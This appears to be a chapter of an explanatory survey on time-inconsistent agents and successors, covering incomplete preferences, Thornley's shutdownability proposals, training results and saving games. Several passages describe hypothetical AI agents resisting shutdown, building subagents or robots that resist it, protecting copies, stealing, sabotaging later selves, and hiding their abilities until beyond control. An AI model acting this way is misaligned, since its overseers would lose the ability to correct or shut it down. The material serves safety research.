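John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but their committee doesn't rank anchovy against either topping. David vetoes a trade from anchovy to pepperoni, and John vetoes a trade from mushroom to anchovy.

Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and then get one offer. If they have mushroom, they can trade it for anchovy, and if they have anchovy, they can trade it for pepperoni. They have four possible plans:

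| Trades accepted | Possible results, equally likely | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Mushroom or anchovy | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mushroom for anchovy | Anchovy either way | 3 | 1 |
| Anchovy for pepperoni | Mushroom or pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Both | Anchovy or pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |

With both vetoes, the committee accepts neither trade. If each member gives up one veto, both gain 0.5 on average. The chance of anchovy stays at ½, while the chance of mushroom shifts to pepperoni. The committee now ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so it can rank all the toppings.

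A simple exchange of vetoes doesn't always work. If they start with anchovy ¾ of the time, accepting both trades lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25, so he refuses the deal. Wentworth and Lorell therefore let the contract use a lottery. Suppose John gives up his veto for certain, while a lottery at signing gives David a ⅓ chance of having to give up his. The chance of anchovy stays at ¾, and the remaining ¼ changes from mushroom to pepperoni. David's average rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

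Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and doesn't rank a third against either. If no three options fit this pattern, a utility function can represent the agent's preferences. They conclude that only agents with utility functions are stable, because other agents will change themselves. An agent with incomplete preferences would also have a reason to build a successor with complete ones.

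Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument rather than a rigorous proof, and they point out several gaps. The members ignore future offers when they vote on trades but consider them when they sign the contract. This could make sense if a designer or a training process arranged the contract beforehand. Otherwise, members who looked ahead might accept a topping they disliked to trade it later, and the contract would have to account for changes in each topping's trade value. The members must also agree on which offers are likely. If they don't, there may be no lottery that appeals to both, though Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets between the members might help.

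### Does the agent need a contract?

Petersen's agent can get the same benefit without a contract because it chooses among whole plans. "Accept neither" is worse than "accept both" by both utility functions, so the agent rules it out. The other three plans are acceptable because none is better than another by both functions. Whichever it picks, changing its preferences beforehand wouldn't have produced a better result by its original standards.

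In the discussion of Petersen's article, Wentworth objects that this makes the agent act as if its preferences were complete from the moment it picks a plan. An agent that accepts both trades acts as if it ranked pepperoni over anchovy and anchovy over mushroom. Wentworth is especially concerned about agents that people want to be able to shut down. Such an agent might start with two acceptable plans, one in which people press the shutdown button and one in which they don't. If it picks the second and carries it out, it may stop them from pressing the button, and it would be little reassurance that it could have picked the other plan.

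Petersen replies that the unranked options still matter. If several options are acceptable, the agent doesn't mind which one it gets, so it has no reason to give anything up to make one more likely than another. He relies on further conditions in Thornley's proposal to determine what the agent does, but acknowledges he hasn't yet worked out how an agent satisfying all of them would behave.

His theorems therefore answer the objection that incomplete preferences must be wasteful. They don't show that an agent will allow people to shut it down, since an agent can avoid waste and still resist shutdown as part of its plan.

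### Preferences between histories of equal length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, tries to use incomplete preferences to make agents shutdownable. An agent with complete preferences will rarely be exactly indifferent about when it shuts down. If an agent that values paperclips is indifferent between a short history and a long one, adding a single paperclip to the long one gives it a reason to resist shutdown. An agent with incomplete preferences can leave the two histories unranked, in which case the extra paperclip need not make it prefer the long one.

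Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory is a possible history of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent may prefer more paperclips to fewer in two histories of the same length, but it has no preference between histories of different lengths, however many paperclips they contain. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

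An agent in the real world wouldn't necessarily resist shutdown at random. Thornley argues that a competent agent assigns some probability to every possible length, whatever it does, so it chooses between gambles over the same lengths. If it doesn't care which length it gets, it shouldn't give anything up to make one more likely, just as someone with no preference between the ice creams on a prize wheel wouldn't bribe the seller to bias the spin. Thornley calls this *Neutrality*.

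Neutrality doesn't settle every choice, because one option may do better in short histories and another in long ones. With some further assumptions, Thornley derives a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*. Under this condition, the agent calculates its expected utility conditional on each history length, then adds up the results, ignoring how its action affects the probability of each length. Designers can give some lengths more weight than others, but the agent's actions can't change those weights.

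The table applies Neutrality+ to two of his examples. The first agent wants paperclips and can resist shutdown by giving up one paperclip. Resisting raises its chance of reaching a second step from 10% to 90%. The second agent wants to increase its user's bank balance and can earn $1 legally or steal $2. Stealing cuts its chance of reaching a second step, where it would earn another $100, from 99% to 1%.

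| Option | Total if it stops after one step | Total if it stops after two steps | Expected total | Neutrality+ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Work | 1 | 101 | 100 | 102 |
| Steal | 2 | 102 | 3 | 104 |

An agent that maximised its expected total would resist shutdown and work honestly. A neutral agent allows shutdown but steals, because it doesn't count a lower chance of a second step as a loss. Thornley acknowledges this recklessness and replies that people could shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing.

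He thinks the agent can keep its unranked preferences without losing out, because it can make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider such resolute choice irrational, but he says it is enough that designers can train an agent to do it. Under Neutrality+, the agent also has little need for such plans after deployment, because it expects to face only gambles over the same set of lengths, and it ranks all of those. The unranked pairs appear in training, where designers use them to train the agent not to care about length.

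### When a neutral agent builds a subagent

Neutrality+ removes the unranked pairs but introduces another source of dynamic inconsistency. Thornley shows this with an example adapted from Soares and colleagues. An agent will earn $1 in each of its first two steps, then either stop or continue to a third. At the start, it doesn't know whether it will get good or bad news, which are equally likely. After bad news, it always continues but earns nothing in the third step. After good news, it has a 20% chance of continuing, but would then earn $3.

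Before the news arrives, the agent can build a robot that resists shutdown on its behalf if the news is good, raising that chance to 80%.

| | Stops after two steps | Continues after bad news | Continues after good news | Average total if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 40% | 50% | 10% | $2.50 |
| Robot | 10% | 50% | 40% | $3.33 |

If the agent stops after two steps, it earns $2 with or without the robot. If it continues, it earns more on average with the robot, because most of its long histories follow bad news without one, while a robot adds more long histories that follow good news. The score is 5.33 with the robot and 4.5 without it, so the agent builds the robot if it is free.

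Now suppose the agent has no robot but can itself resist shutdown after good news, at a cost of 10 cents in the second step. At the start, a plan to resist scores about 5.19, compared with 4.5 for a plan not to. Once the good news has arrived, resisting lowers the agent's earnings by 10 cents whether or not the agent continues. It therefore doesn't resist, abandoning the plan it ranked best even though its formula hasn't changed and it has learned nothing the plan didn't allow for.

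Hammond's argument implies this kind of conflict, and Thornley notes that neutral agents violate the independence axiom. The robot will carry out the original plan but the agent will not, so at the start the agent would pay up to about 42 cents to build the robot.

Thornley replies that the agent can influence its shutdown in this way only if it can bind itself, or an agent it controls, before the news arrives. Building the robot takes resources, so a high enough cost will deter the agent, and people can raise the cost or watch for such robots. In the example, a cost of 50 cents would be enough. But the agent would pay more if it could earn more, up to about $42 if the third step offered $300 instead of $3.

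He also considers agents that build subagents to get more work done. He acknowledges that these subagents might resist shutdown, but argues that copying is the easiest way to make them and that exact copies will also be neutral. To build a capable subagent that wasn't neutral, the agent would probably have to train one. It would then have the same difficulty people have in giving an AI the right goals, and people could more easily notice what it was doing.

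This reply doesn't guarantee suitable subagents. Thornley's aim is narrower than the one Soares and colleagues set in 2015, which was for an agent to preserve people's ability to correct it even as it changes itself and creates new agents. Copying also doesn't help when the agent wants a subagent that differs from it. In the example with the news, a copy that took over after the good news would allow shutdown, so the agent wants the robot instead.

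A neutral agent might protect its copies from shutdown. Thornley says such an agent will still accept some loss to avoid other kinds of damage, such as being hit by a car, because damage lowers its results in histories of the same length. Shutting down one of its helpers also lowers those results. Suppose an agent may run for one or two steps and has a helper that makes 3 paperclips per step. People want to stop the helper after the first step, and the agent can prevent this by giving up one paperclip in that step.

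| | Paperclips if the agent runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Neutrality+ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let people stop the helper | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Protect the helper | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The agent protects the helper even though neither would use resources to protect itself. If the helper is an exact copy, it has the same kind of reason to protect the agent, because each copy is neutral only about its own shutdown. Designers could instead define length by a signal that shuts down the whole group. The agents would then be neutral about that signal, but they might still resist if people tried to stop only one of them.

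Koen Holtman's 2020 design has a different weakness. It adjusts the agent's utility function so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not people shut it down. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues group it with other utility indifference proposals and object that such agents have no incentive to preserve their ability to shut down safely.

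This could affect which subagent the agent builds. In a toy model, it can build one with a working off switch or one without, and both would do the same work if nobody shut them down. If both take the same resources to build, the agent is indifferent and may build either. If the switch takes one extra unit of resources, the agent builds the subagent without it. A small bonus for including the switch would make the agent include it when the resources are equal, but otherwise the bonus would have to outweigh the extra unit.

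### Training agents to choose lengths at random

Thornley and colleagues have tested whether training can produce the preferences his proposal needs. Their agents move around small grids and collect coins. In the main example, the agent has four steps unless it presses a button that adds another four. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 if it doesn't press the button and 3 if it does.

An ordinary reward function would teach the agent always to press the button. Thornley and colleagues instead group the runs into series of 64, and reduce the reward for a length the agent has chosen often in the current series. With two possible lengths, they multiply the reward in run *i* by

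0.9^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/2)

where *N* is the number of earlier runs in the series that had the same length. If the agent chose the long history in each of the first four runs, the multiplier in the fifth is 0.9², or 0.81, for another long history and 0.9⁻², or about 1.23, for a short one. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't simply alternate. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and then collect the best coin available. Before applying the multiplier, Thornley and colleagues also divide each reward by the most the agent could have collected in a history of that length, so neither length pays more in itself.

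They measure *neutrality* by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses each half the time. *Usefulness* is the average share of the available coin value that it collects, given the length it chose. In the May 2026 version of their paper, they report these averages for 10 agents trained with each reward function:

| Reward function | Neutrality | Usefulness |
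|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| Reduced for repeated lengths | 0.9945 | 0.900 |

A neutrality of 0.199 means choosing one length about 97% of the time, and a neutrality of 0.9945 means a split of about 54 to 46. Both groups trained for 131,072 runs and learned to collect coins about equally quickly.

Designers of more capable agents may not know how much an agent could achieve in each length of time, so Thornley and colleagues also trained agents without dividing the rewards. When one coin was worth 1 and the other anything from 0.1 to 10, neutrality stayed above 0.5. An agent with a neutrality of 0.5 chooses one length about 89% of the time. Thornley and colleagues think that even this little randomness might make an advanced agent unwilling to give anything up to influence its shutdown, but they couldn't test that with their simple agents.

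Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this measure of usefulness does not reflect how much coin value an agent gives up. In the main grid, an agent that always presses the button and takes the best coin collects 3, while one that presses it half the time averages 2.5. Both count as fully useful if we ignore the small discount for delay. If the long history offered a coin worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51, and both agents would still count as fully useful. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they end up in jail, they would be better off not paying their taxes. That person ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

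In reply to a similar objection, Thornley says that the taxpayer prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail, whereas the neutral agent has no such preference between short and long histories. The agent therefore isn't making a mistake by its own standards. But its user may still want the better coin, so Thorstad's point about lost performance stands. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely the agent would otherwise be to resist a shutdown that mattered.

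Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extend the training to neural networks and language models. Their summary of the results reports that the neural-network agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents with ordinary rewards, depending on the training algorithm. They also tested two language models in a new setting where the models could pay to influence when shutdown happened:

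| Measure | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62, 0.30 | 0.42, 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the most likely choice | 0.59, 0.01 | 0.53, 0.00 |

The training clearly affected behaviour in a setting the models hadn't trained on. But Thornley's argument requires an agent that never pays such costs, and Qwen still paid them with an average probability of 0.30. A model that paid with probability 0.30 on each of ten independent occasions would pay at least once about 97% of the time.

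## How an agent acts when it expects its successor to abandon its plan

An agent that foresees a disagreement with its successor can act before handing over. In the transfer example with direct altruism, Agent 0 wants Agent 1 to give up 1 unit so that Agent 2 gains 2, but Agent 1 will refuse unless Agent 0 intervenes. The table compares some of Agent 0's options.

| What Agent 0 does | Agent 0's score | Agent 1's score |
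|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Binds Agent 1 to make the transfer | +0.24, minus the cost of binding | −0.2 |
| Pays Agent 1 0.2 units to make the transfer | +0.12 | 0 |
| Sets up a smaller transfer, in which Agent 1 gives up 0.2 and Agent 2 gains 0.6 | +0.112 | +0.04 |

Agent 0 would give up as much as 0.24 units of its own payoff to bind Agent 1. It would give up the same amount to build an Agent 1 that wanted to make the transfer, as long as Agent 0 still judged Agent 1's welfare by the original standard.

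A payment of 0.2 units to Agent 1 costs Agent 0 only 0.12, because Agent 0 values Agent 1's gain at 0.08. Paying is therefore better for Agent 0 than using a lock that costs more than 0.12, but the payment has to depend on the transfer, or Agent 1 will keep the payment and still refuse to make the transfer. Agent 1 favours the smaller transfer, so that one needs no enforcement. If Agent 0 can arrange the smaller transfer, a lock on the larger one is worth only the difference in value between the two, 0.128.

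Agent 0 can also keep its resources or decline to build a successor. The agent with weights 1, ½, ½ did this when it used its block of computing time at once.

### Locks and enforcers

A commitment is less secure if another agent has to enforce it. Suppose Agent 0 sets aside 0.1 units for an enforcer that will punish Agent 1 for refusing to transfer 0.2 units. Agent 1 can then offer the enforcer 0.11 units to cancel the contract. Agent 1 would still lose less than if it made the transfer.

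Krusell, Kuruşçu and Smith (2002), in *Equilibrium Welfare and Government Policy with Quasi-geometric Discounting*, argue that forward-looking people will foresee such bargains and not bother with the contract, unless the parties will go on dealing with each other forever. In the transfer example, a larger fee could work. Agent 0 will pay up to 0.24, and Agent 1 will pay no more than 0.2 to escape, so a fee between those amounts keeps the enforcer to the contract if giving way means losing the fee. A lock built into hardware leaves Agent 1 with nobody to bribe, though a more capable successor may find a way around it.

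Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* studies a partial lock, an asset whose owner must start selling it one period before the money arrives. Agent 0 could similarly leave computing hours that take one period to release. Agent 1 could order the release, but only Agent 2 could use the hours. The lock would fail if Agent 1 could borrow other hours and promise the locked ones as repayment. Laibson suggests that financial innovation may have lowered US savings rates by making assets easier to turn into cash, thus removing opportunities for commitment.

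### How much to leave a successor

Whether Agent 0 should leave less to a successor it can't bind depends on how quickly extra resources lose value. In the earlier example, a chain had 172 hours of computing time to spread over three dates, with weights of 1, 0.4 and 0.32. The table shows how many hours a naive and a sophisticated agent at date 0 would each leave.

| Value of *h* hours | Naive agent leaves | Sophisticated agent leaves |
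|---|---|---|
| √*h* | 35.8 | 33.3 |
| log *h* | 72 | 72 |
| −1/*h* | 93.8 | 94.4 |

Agent 1's overuse has two opposing effects on how much good, by Agent 0's standard, each hour left behind does. It does less good because Agent 1 uses too much of it. But the overuse also leaves Agent 2 short, so any extra hours that reach Agent 2 are worth more. The second effect is stronger when the value of each additional hour falls quickly, as in the last row, and the two cancel exactly when value is logarithmic in hours.

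In *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) prove a general version of this for this family of utility functions. The sophisticated agent saves at least as large a share as the naive one in every period if value levels off at least as quickly as the logarithm, and a smaller share otherwise. An agent that foresees the disagreement may therefore leave its successor more than one that doesn't.

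### The saving game

When every agent in the line faces the same problem, each one's best choice may depend on what the others will do. *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (Phelps and Pollak, 1968) treats saving by successive generations as a game. Each generation inherits a stock, uses part of it and leaves the rest, but can't control what later generations do with what they inherit. In an *equilibrium*, no generation can do better by changing its own saving while the others leave theirs unchanged.

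Krusell and colleagues solve a version with quasi-hyperbolic weights, constant returns and logarithmic value. Each generation saves this share of its wealth:

βδ/(1 − δ(1 − β))

With β = ½ and δ = 0.8, the values that direct altruism produced, each generation saves ⅔ of its wealth. The weights it puts on its own and later generations' consumption (1, 0.4, 0.32 and so on) add up to 3, and its own consumption has a weight of 1, so it consumes a third. Its weights on later generations fall by a constant factor of 0.8, so it wants each of them to save ⅘. But each of them gives its own consumption a weight of 1 and the next generation's only 0.4, so it saves ⅔.

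Suppose that whatever a generation leaves grows by 40% before the next one inherits it. If every generation saved ⅘ of the stock, the stock would grow by 12% per generation, but each saves ⅔, so it shrinks by about 7%.

Every generation would gain if all of them, including the first, saved about 77%. Later generations would also gain from inheriting more. But with logarithmic value, each generation does best by saving ⅔ whatever the others save, so none has a reason to save more on its own. The first generation would give up about 14% of its stock to bind all its successors to saving ⅘, while itself saving only ⅔ of what remained.

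An observer might not notice the inconsistency. Barro shows in *Ramsey Meets Laibson in the Neoclassical Growth Model* that with logarithmic utility and no means of commitment, the equilibrium looks the same as in the standard model. In the example, a consistent chain with a constant discount factor of ⅔ would also save ⅔ at every date. The observer could tell the chains apart by offering each a way to lock in its plan, since only the inconsistent chain would pay for it.

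Krusell and colleagues find that a single planner in charge of everybody's saving does worse than a market of separate savers if the planner has the same preferences as they do and can't bind its own successors. Both the planner and the separate savers save partly because a richer successor will save more. The planner takes into account that extra saving lowers the return on capital, while each separate saver treats the return as fixed and so expects a larger response from its successor. If a third of output goes to the owners of capital, the separate savers in their model save about 22% of output and the planner saves about 15%. Under the best plan, later generations would save about 27%.

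### Who gains from a commitment

Binding Agent 1 makes it worse off in the transfer example, but binding all the later generations in the saving game can make each of them better off. Starting from the same stock, a generation does better by its own standard when it and its successors must save ⅘ than when they are all free to save ⅔. It would do better still if it alone were exempt from the requirement.

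In *Perfect and total altruism across the generations*, Fels and Zeckhauser (2008) consider generations that care about their predecessors as well as their successors. They argue that if each generation could assure earlier ones that it would take their wishes into account, everyone would probably benefit, including the generations that bound themselves.

Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2014) find in *Second-best national saving and growth with intergenerational disagreement* that commitment can instead harm later generations. In their model, each generation lives for two periods, so young and old overlap, and a government weighs the welfare of both. The old care about the young, but not the reverse, and both care about future generations. The old's current consumption therefore gets relatively little weight, and the government favours the future over the present.

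With logarithmic value, a δ of 0.8 and equal weight on the welfare of young and old, their formulas give a β of about 1.45. The government saves about 85% of the economy's wealth but wants its successors to save only 80%. If it could bind them, later generations would inherit less. If whoever directs a chain of AI versions weighs the interests of old and new versions this way, a chain whose versions work side by side could therefore have the opposite bias from one where each version replaces the last.

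### Calculating the equilibrium

An agent has to work out what its successors will do before it can choose the best plan they will follow. The usual standard is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a set of instructions under which no agent can gain at any choice point by departing from its own instructions if later agents follow theirs. This includes choice points that are reached only if an agent has already departed from its instructions.

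Ordinary reinforcement learning methods can choose the wrong action here, because they often calculate the value of a choice from the next agent's valuation of what follows. Suppose each agent in a chain gives weights of 1, 0.4 and 0.32 to outcomes now, one period away and two periods away. The chain can take 6 units at date 0, 10 at date 1 or 30 at date 2. Agent 1 waits, because 0.4 × 30 = 12 is more than 10. If Agent 0 discounts Agent 1's value of 12 by 0.4, it gets 4.8 and takes the 6 units. But Agent 0 values 30 units two periods away at 0.32 × 30 = 9.6, so it should wait.

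Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, propose *backward policy iteration* for problems with a fixed end date. The method works back from the last decision, searching at each date for the action that the agent at that date ranks best from its own position, given what later agents will do. They show that it ends at a subgame-perfect equilibrium after finitely many steps.

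Two training algorithms adapt the method and have been tested on an investment problem in which the agent aims for a high average return with little variance. Such an agent can be inconsistent even without discounting, because the variance it tries to limit at the start includes risks that will be settled before it makes later choices.

Lesmana and Pun prefer these plans to a binding commitment partly because a plan made at the start may poorly suit later conditions. That is a good reason for flexibility when something happens that the agent hadn't considered, but it is a weaker objection to a full plan.

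An endless chain of successors has no last decision to work back from. Balbus and colleagues prove that equilibria still exist for a broad class of directly altruistic generations when chance affects how much each one inherits. Their method repeatedly narrows a set of possible saving rules and the welfare they produce. It must track the rules too because an agent that cares beyond its immediate successor needs to know what several later agents will do. The saving rules in these equilibria can cycle or keep changing from one generation to the next.

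### Threats and distrust

An endless chain of agents can sometimes reach a better result if they respond to what their predecessors did. In the saving game, suppose each generation saves 77% as long as all earlier ones have, and everyone goes back to saving ⅔ if any generation departs from this rule. Each generation then follows the rule, because departing would bring back the original equilibrium, which is worse for it. The threat is credible because saving ⅔ is each generation's best choice when the others do the same.

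Krusell and colleagues exclude arrangements like this by assuming that each generation responds only to the stock it inherits. The arrangement also fails if the chain of generations has a known end. The last generation that can save ignores the rule because nobody is left to punish it. The same reasoning then applies to the generation before it.

Threats can also keep agents that share a goal in a bad pattern. *Identities as Schelling Fences for Embedded Agents* (2026) treats one agent as a series of *temporal instances*, each choosing one action. In an informal example, Dean wants to work hard, but he stays up late working because he doesn't believe his future selves would work hard if he rested. The formal model gives all instances the same reward and doesn't need hyperbolic discounting, so their distrust doesn't come from conflicting preferences.

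Suppose each instance can choose good work worth 2, routine work worth 1, or nothing. Every instance expects the others to do routine work if all their predecessors have, and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, continuing the routine is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Switching to good work is worth only 2, because all later instances would then do nothing. All the instances therefore choose routine work and predict one another correctly, although good work by every instance would be worth 20.

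The threat is weak because it hurts whoever carries it out. If one instance did good work anyway, the next would gain nothing by punishing it and 2 by doing good work too. This matters because the analysis is about whether later instances would follow through. The pattern is not a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires each instance's instruction to be its best choice even after an earlier instance has departed from the pattern. If the instances share a reward, have a constant discount factor and can see what came before, every subgame-perfect equilibrium achieves the best possible result. This doesn't apply to the saving game, because its generations don't share a goal.

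The analysis treats subgame perfection as an incomplete account of behavior, since people sometimes punish others at a cost to themselves. Its conjecture is that instances can coordinate through a shared *identity*, a picture of what kind of agent they are, without working out one another's beliefs. A recovering alcoholic may refuse a drink because sobriety has become part of who she is, rather than because she has calculated how a lapse would affect her later choices. An identity built on distrust could also make a self-destructive threat credible. The conjecture has not yet been formally stated or proved.

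### Constraining a later self or rewriting it

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) argue in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad, human-like abilities, may disagree with its later self. In their example, an agent values a payoff by dividing it by one plus the number of days until it arrives. On Monday, the agent prefers 30 on Wednesday, worth 30/3 = 10, to 16 on Tuesday, worth 16/2 = 8. On Tuesday, the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 is worth 30/2 = 15, so the agent takes the 16.

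Miller and Yampolskiy think an AGI will almost certainly have inconsistent preferences if its utility function emerges unpredictably from its code, because most ways of discounting are inconsistent. This doesn't follow, because we can infer little from the number of possible formulas about which ones training tends to produce. Their case is stronger for an AGI that takes its preferences from people, who are often inconsistent. Designers may also have practical reasons to use inconsistent discounting. Lesmana and Pun cite 2019 work by William Fedus and colleagues, in which adding hyperbolic discounting as a learning task improved an agent's performance in several domains.

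An AGI that foresaw the problem might reduce its later self's intelligence and resources, or corrupt the information that self receives. The later self would then know that its predecessor had been better placed to decide, and might follow instructions to avoid a bad mistake. In the example, suppose the sabotage gives the Tuesday agent a 90% chance of collecting the 16 if it acts on its own judgement. That option is now worth 0.9 × 16 = 14.4, so the agent does better to follow instructions and wait for the 30.

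Miller and Yampolskiy acknowledge that this is dangerous, and that it fails if the later self will face more situations than its predecessor can cover with instructions. A builder usually wants a more capable successor to handle exactly those situations.

One objection is that a capable agent would rewrite its preferences, and Miller and Yampolskiy show how it could. The original agent weights a payoff *t* periods away by 1/(1 + *t*). The rewritten agent uses 1/(1 + *t* + *m*), where *m* is the number of periods since the rewrite. If the agent rewrites itself on Monday, *m* is 1 on Tuesday. The 16 is then worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 is worth 30/3 = 10, as on Monday, so the agent waits for the 30.

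They give six reasons why an AGI might not do this, at least at first, but the reasons differ in how much they count against the objection:

- **It can't.** Its designers may have prevented it from changing its utility function. This is the strongest reason, though it is less persuasive if the agent can build a separate successor with whatever utility function it likes.
- **It doesn't want to.** It may dislike changing itself, or the change may interfere with another goal. On Monday, the rewrite is worth 10 − 8 = 2 in the example, so any greater dislike would prevent it.
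- **It can bind its later self in another way.** The agent then avoids the rewrite but still gets the behaviour it wants.
- **It is hiding its abilities.** It may wait until people can no longer control it. This explains a delay, not a permanent refusal.
- **It is too busy.** After a sudden rise in intelligence, even a few nanoseconds might cost it resources that the expansion of the universe would put out of reach. This also explains only a delay.
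- **It has no reliable clock.** Under relativity, time passes at different rates for agents that move at very different speeds or are in different gravitational fields.

The clock problem can also arise in a more ordinary way, in software. Suppose two copies use the rewritten formula, but one is paused most of the time and counts only the periods in which it runs. When the paused copy has reached *m* = 1, the other has reached *m* = 9. The paused copy gives a payoff one period away ⅔ of the weight of an immediate one, while the other gives it 10/11. If both are offered 16 now or 20 next period, the paused copy values the 20 at 13.3 now and takes the 16, while the other values it at 18.2 and waits. They would agree if both counted from the same calendar date.

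The case for rewriting is therefore strong if an agent discounts in this way and can edit itself easily and safely. But the rewrite leaves the agent's original preference for its own present in place. It lets that agent act on the preference once and stops later agents from doing the same.

The case is weaker if the agent uses its successor's new formula to judge the successor's total welfare. As in the transfer example, a more generous successor then makes the agent want still more generosity. Miller and Yampolskiy's formula avoids this problem because it discounts payoffs from using resources, not the welfare of later agents.

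### Same values, different decision rules

A builder may want its successor to decide differently even if both want the same thing. This can happen when someone predicts their choices, as in *Newcomb's problem*. A predictor studies an agent and then prepares two boxes. The first always contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

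In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist takes both boxes because its choice can't change what they contain. If the predictor is always right, the agent gets $1,000. If the agent can build a successor before the predictor studies it, however, the successor's design affects the prediction. The builder then has a causal reason to make a successor that takes only the second box and gets $1 million. It would pay up to $999,000 for such a successor instead of one that takes both. If the predictor is right with probability *q*, the builder still prefers the one-box successor whenever *q* is above 0.5005.

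The builder's best plan is to take one box, but an exact copy of the builder would take both when its turn came. The chain is dynamically inconsistent even though both agents care only about money. The consistency proof assumes that a choice affects only what comes after it, so this case doesn't contradict it.

A builder that reasons causally wants its successor to take one box if the successor's design influenced the prediction, and both boxes if the prediction came before the design. For example, if the predictor studied the builder yesterday and has already filled the boxes, the successor's design can't change their contents. A successor that takes both boxes then gets $1,000 more, whether or not the second box is full.

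If the builder could choose only between a successor that always took one box and one that always took both, it would need to know which predictions to expect. The one-box successor would get $999,000 more than the two-box successor from each later prediction and $1,000 less from each earlier one, so a single later prediction would make up for as many as 999 earlier ones.

Miller and Yampolskiy, drawing on Omohundro, suggest that an AGI might give itself a dislike of yielding to blackmail if potential blackmailers can see the change. A causal decision theorist would approve of making this change before anyone threatens the AGI, because it would deter future threats.

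Suppose a blackmailer studied the builder's program yesterday and worked out what kind of successor it would build. The blackmailer threatens to do $100 of damage unless it receives $10, but it makes the threat only if it expects the successor to pay. The builder can't change that prediction, so it builds a successor that will pay $10 to avoid losing $100. The blackmailer foresaw this and sends the threat. If the builder had been an agent that builds successors that refuse to pay, the blackmailer would not have sent it.

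A causal decision theorist's choice of successor also depends on what other agents reward. If someone paid enough to agents that always chose the first option in alphabetical order, the theorist would build a successor that did so.

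## Whether disagreement with a successor is irrational

If an outgoing mayor pays a contractor to put up a statue and the incoming mayor pays the same contractor to take it down, the town has wasted its money, but neither mayor has been irrational, because they wanted different things. If one mayor did both without learning anything in between, we would suspect that something was wrong with her preferences. Likewise, an agent that spends resources to bind its successor may have defective preferences or just an ordinary conflict of interest, depending on whether the two are the same agent. The test of dynamic consistency doesn't determine whether they are, because it compares rankings at different choice points regardless of who holds them.

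### One agent or two

A body, its memories and its causal history usually go together in people, but they can be separated in software. The table compares four later agents with an earlier one. "Model weights" here means a model's learned numbers, not the weights used in discounting.

| Later agent | Same model weights | Has the earlier agent's memories | Same formula for ranking options | Descends from the earlier agent |
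|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same program, paused and restarted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A copy started without the logs | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A retrained version that keeps the logs | No | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| Another developer's model, given the logs and the formula | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Shared weights, shared memories and causal descent are each not enough to settle whether a successor is the same agent. North and South had the same model weights, but each could gain by making the other lose. A minor update changes the weights but gives little reason to say that there is a new agent. A developer can copy memories into several programs, or wipe them from one. Causal descent also connects a parent to a child, and they are different agents.

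Shared goals are also a poor test of whether two agents count as one. If the test required them to rank outcomes alike, then by definition no agent could disagree with itself. Requiring only that they follow the same formula is too weak, because two strangers can both follow the rule "put myself first".

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that what matters in survival is psychological continuity with the right sort of cause, rather than identity. This continuity includes links of memory, intention and character. It comes in degrees, and one person can have it with two successors, though they can't be identical to both. A retrained version that keeps the logs would then be partly a continuation of the earlier agent. If irrationality depended on this relation, a disagreement between the earlier agent and the retrained version would be only partly a defect.

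*Rationality and Synchronic Identity* considers the parallel problem at a single time. One agent that believes both a claim and its opposite is irrational, but two agents that each hold one of those beliefs are not, and sometimes it is unclear how many agents there are. The paper rejects several criteria for counting them, accepts that there are vastly more agents than we usually recognise, and argues that which ones we should evaluate depends on our purposes. By extension, the owner of a chain could evaluate it as one agent when asking whether it wastes resources, and evaluate Agent 1 alone when deciding whether to trust it with a job.

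The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests also testing whether an agent stays accountable to the same large-scale concerns over time. Inconsistency may be inevitable for an agent too fragmented to have such concerns. The three agents that work on mathematical problems share one, since they all want problems solved. By this test, their disagreement is as puzzling as a person's, even if they are separate programs.

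### Judging each agent at its own time

Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that we don't need to settle questions of identity to say what an agent ought to believe. In his example, a machine in New York scans a woman, destroys her body and creates two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as one of them, both or neither. But if the duplicate in Los Angeles learns something new, we can work out what it should believe from its evidence.

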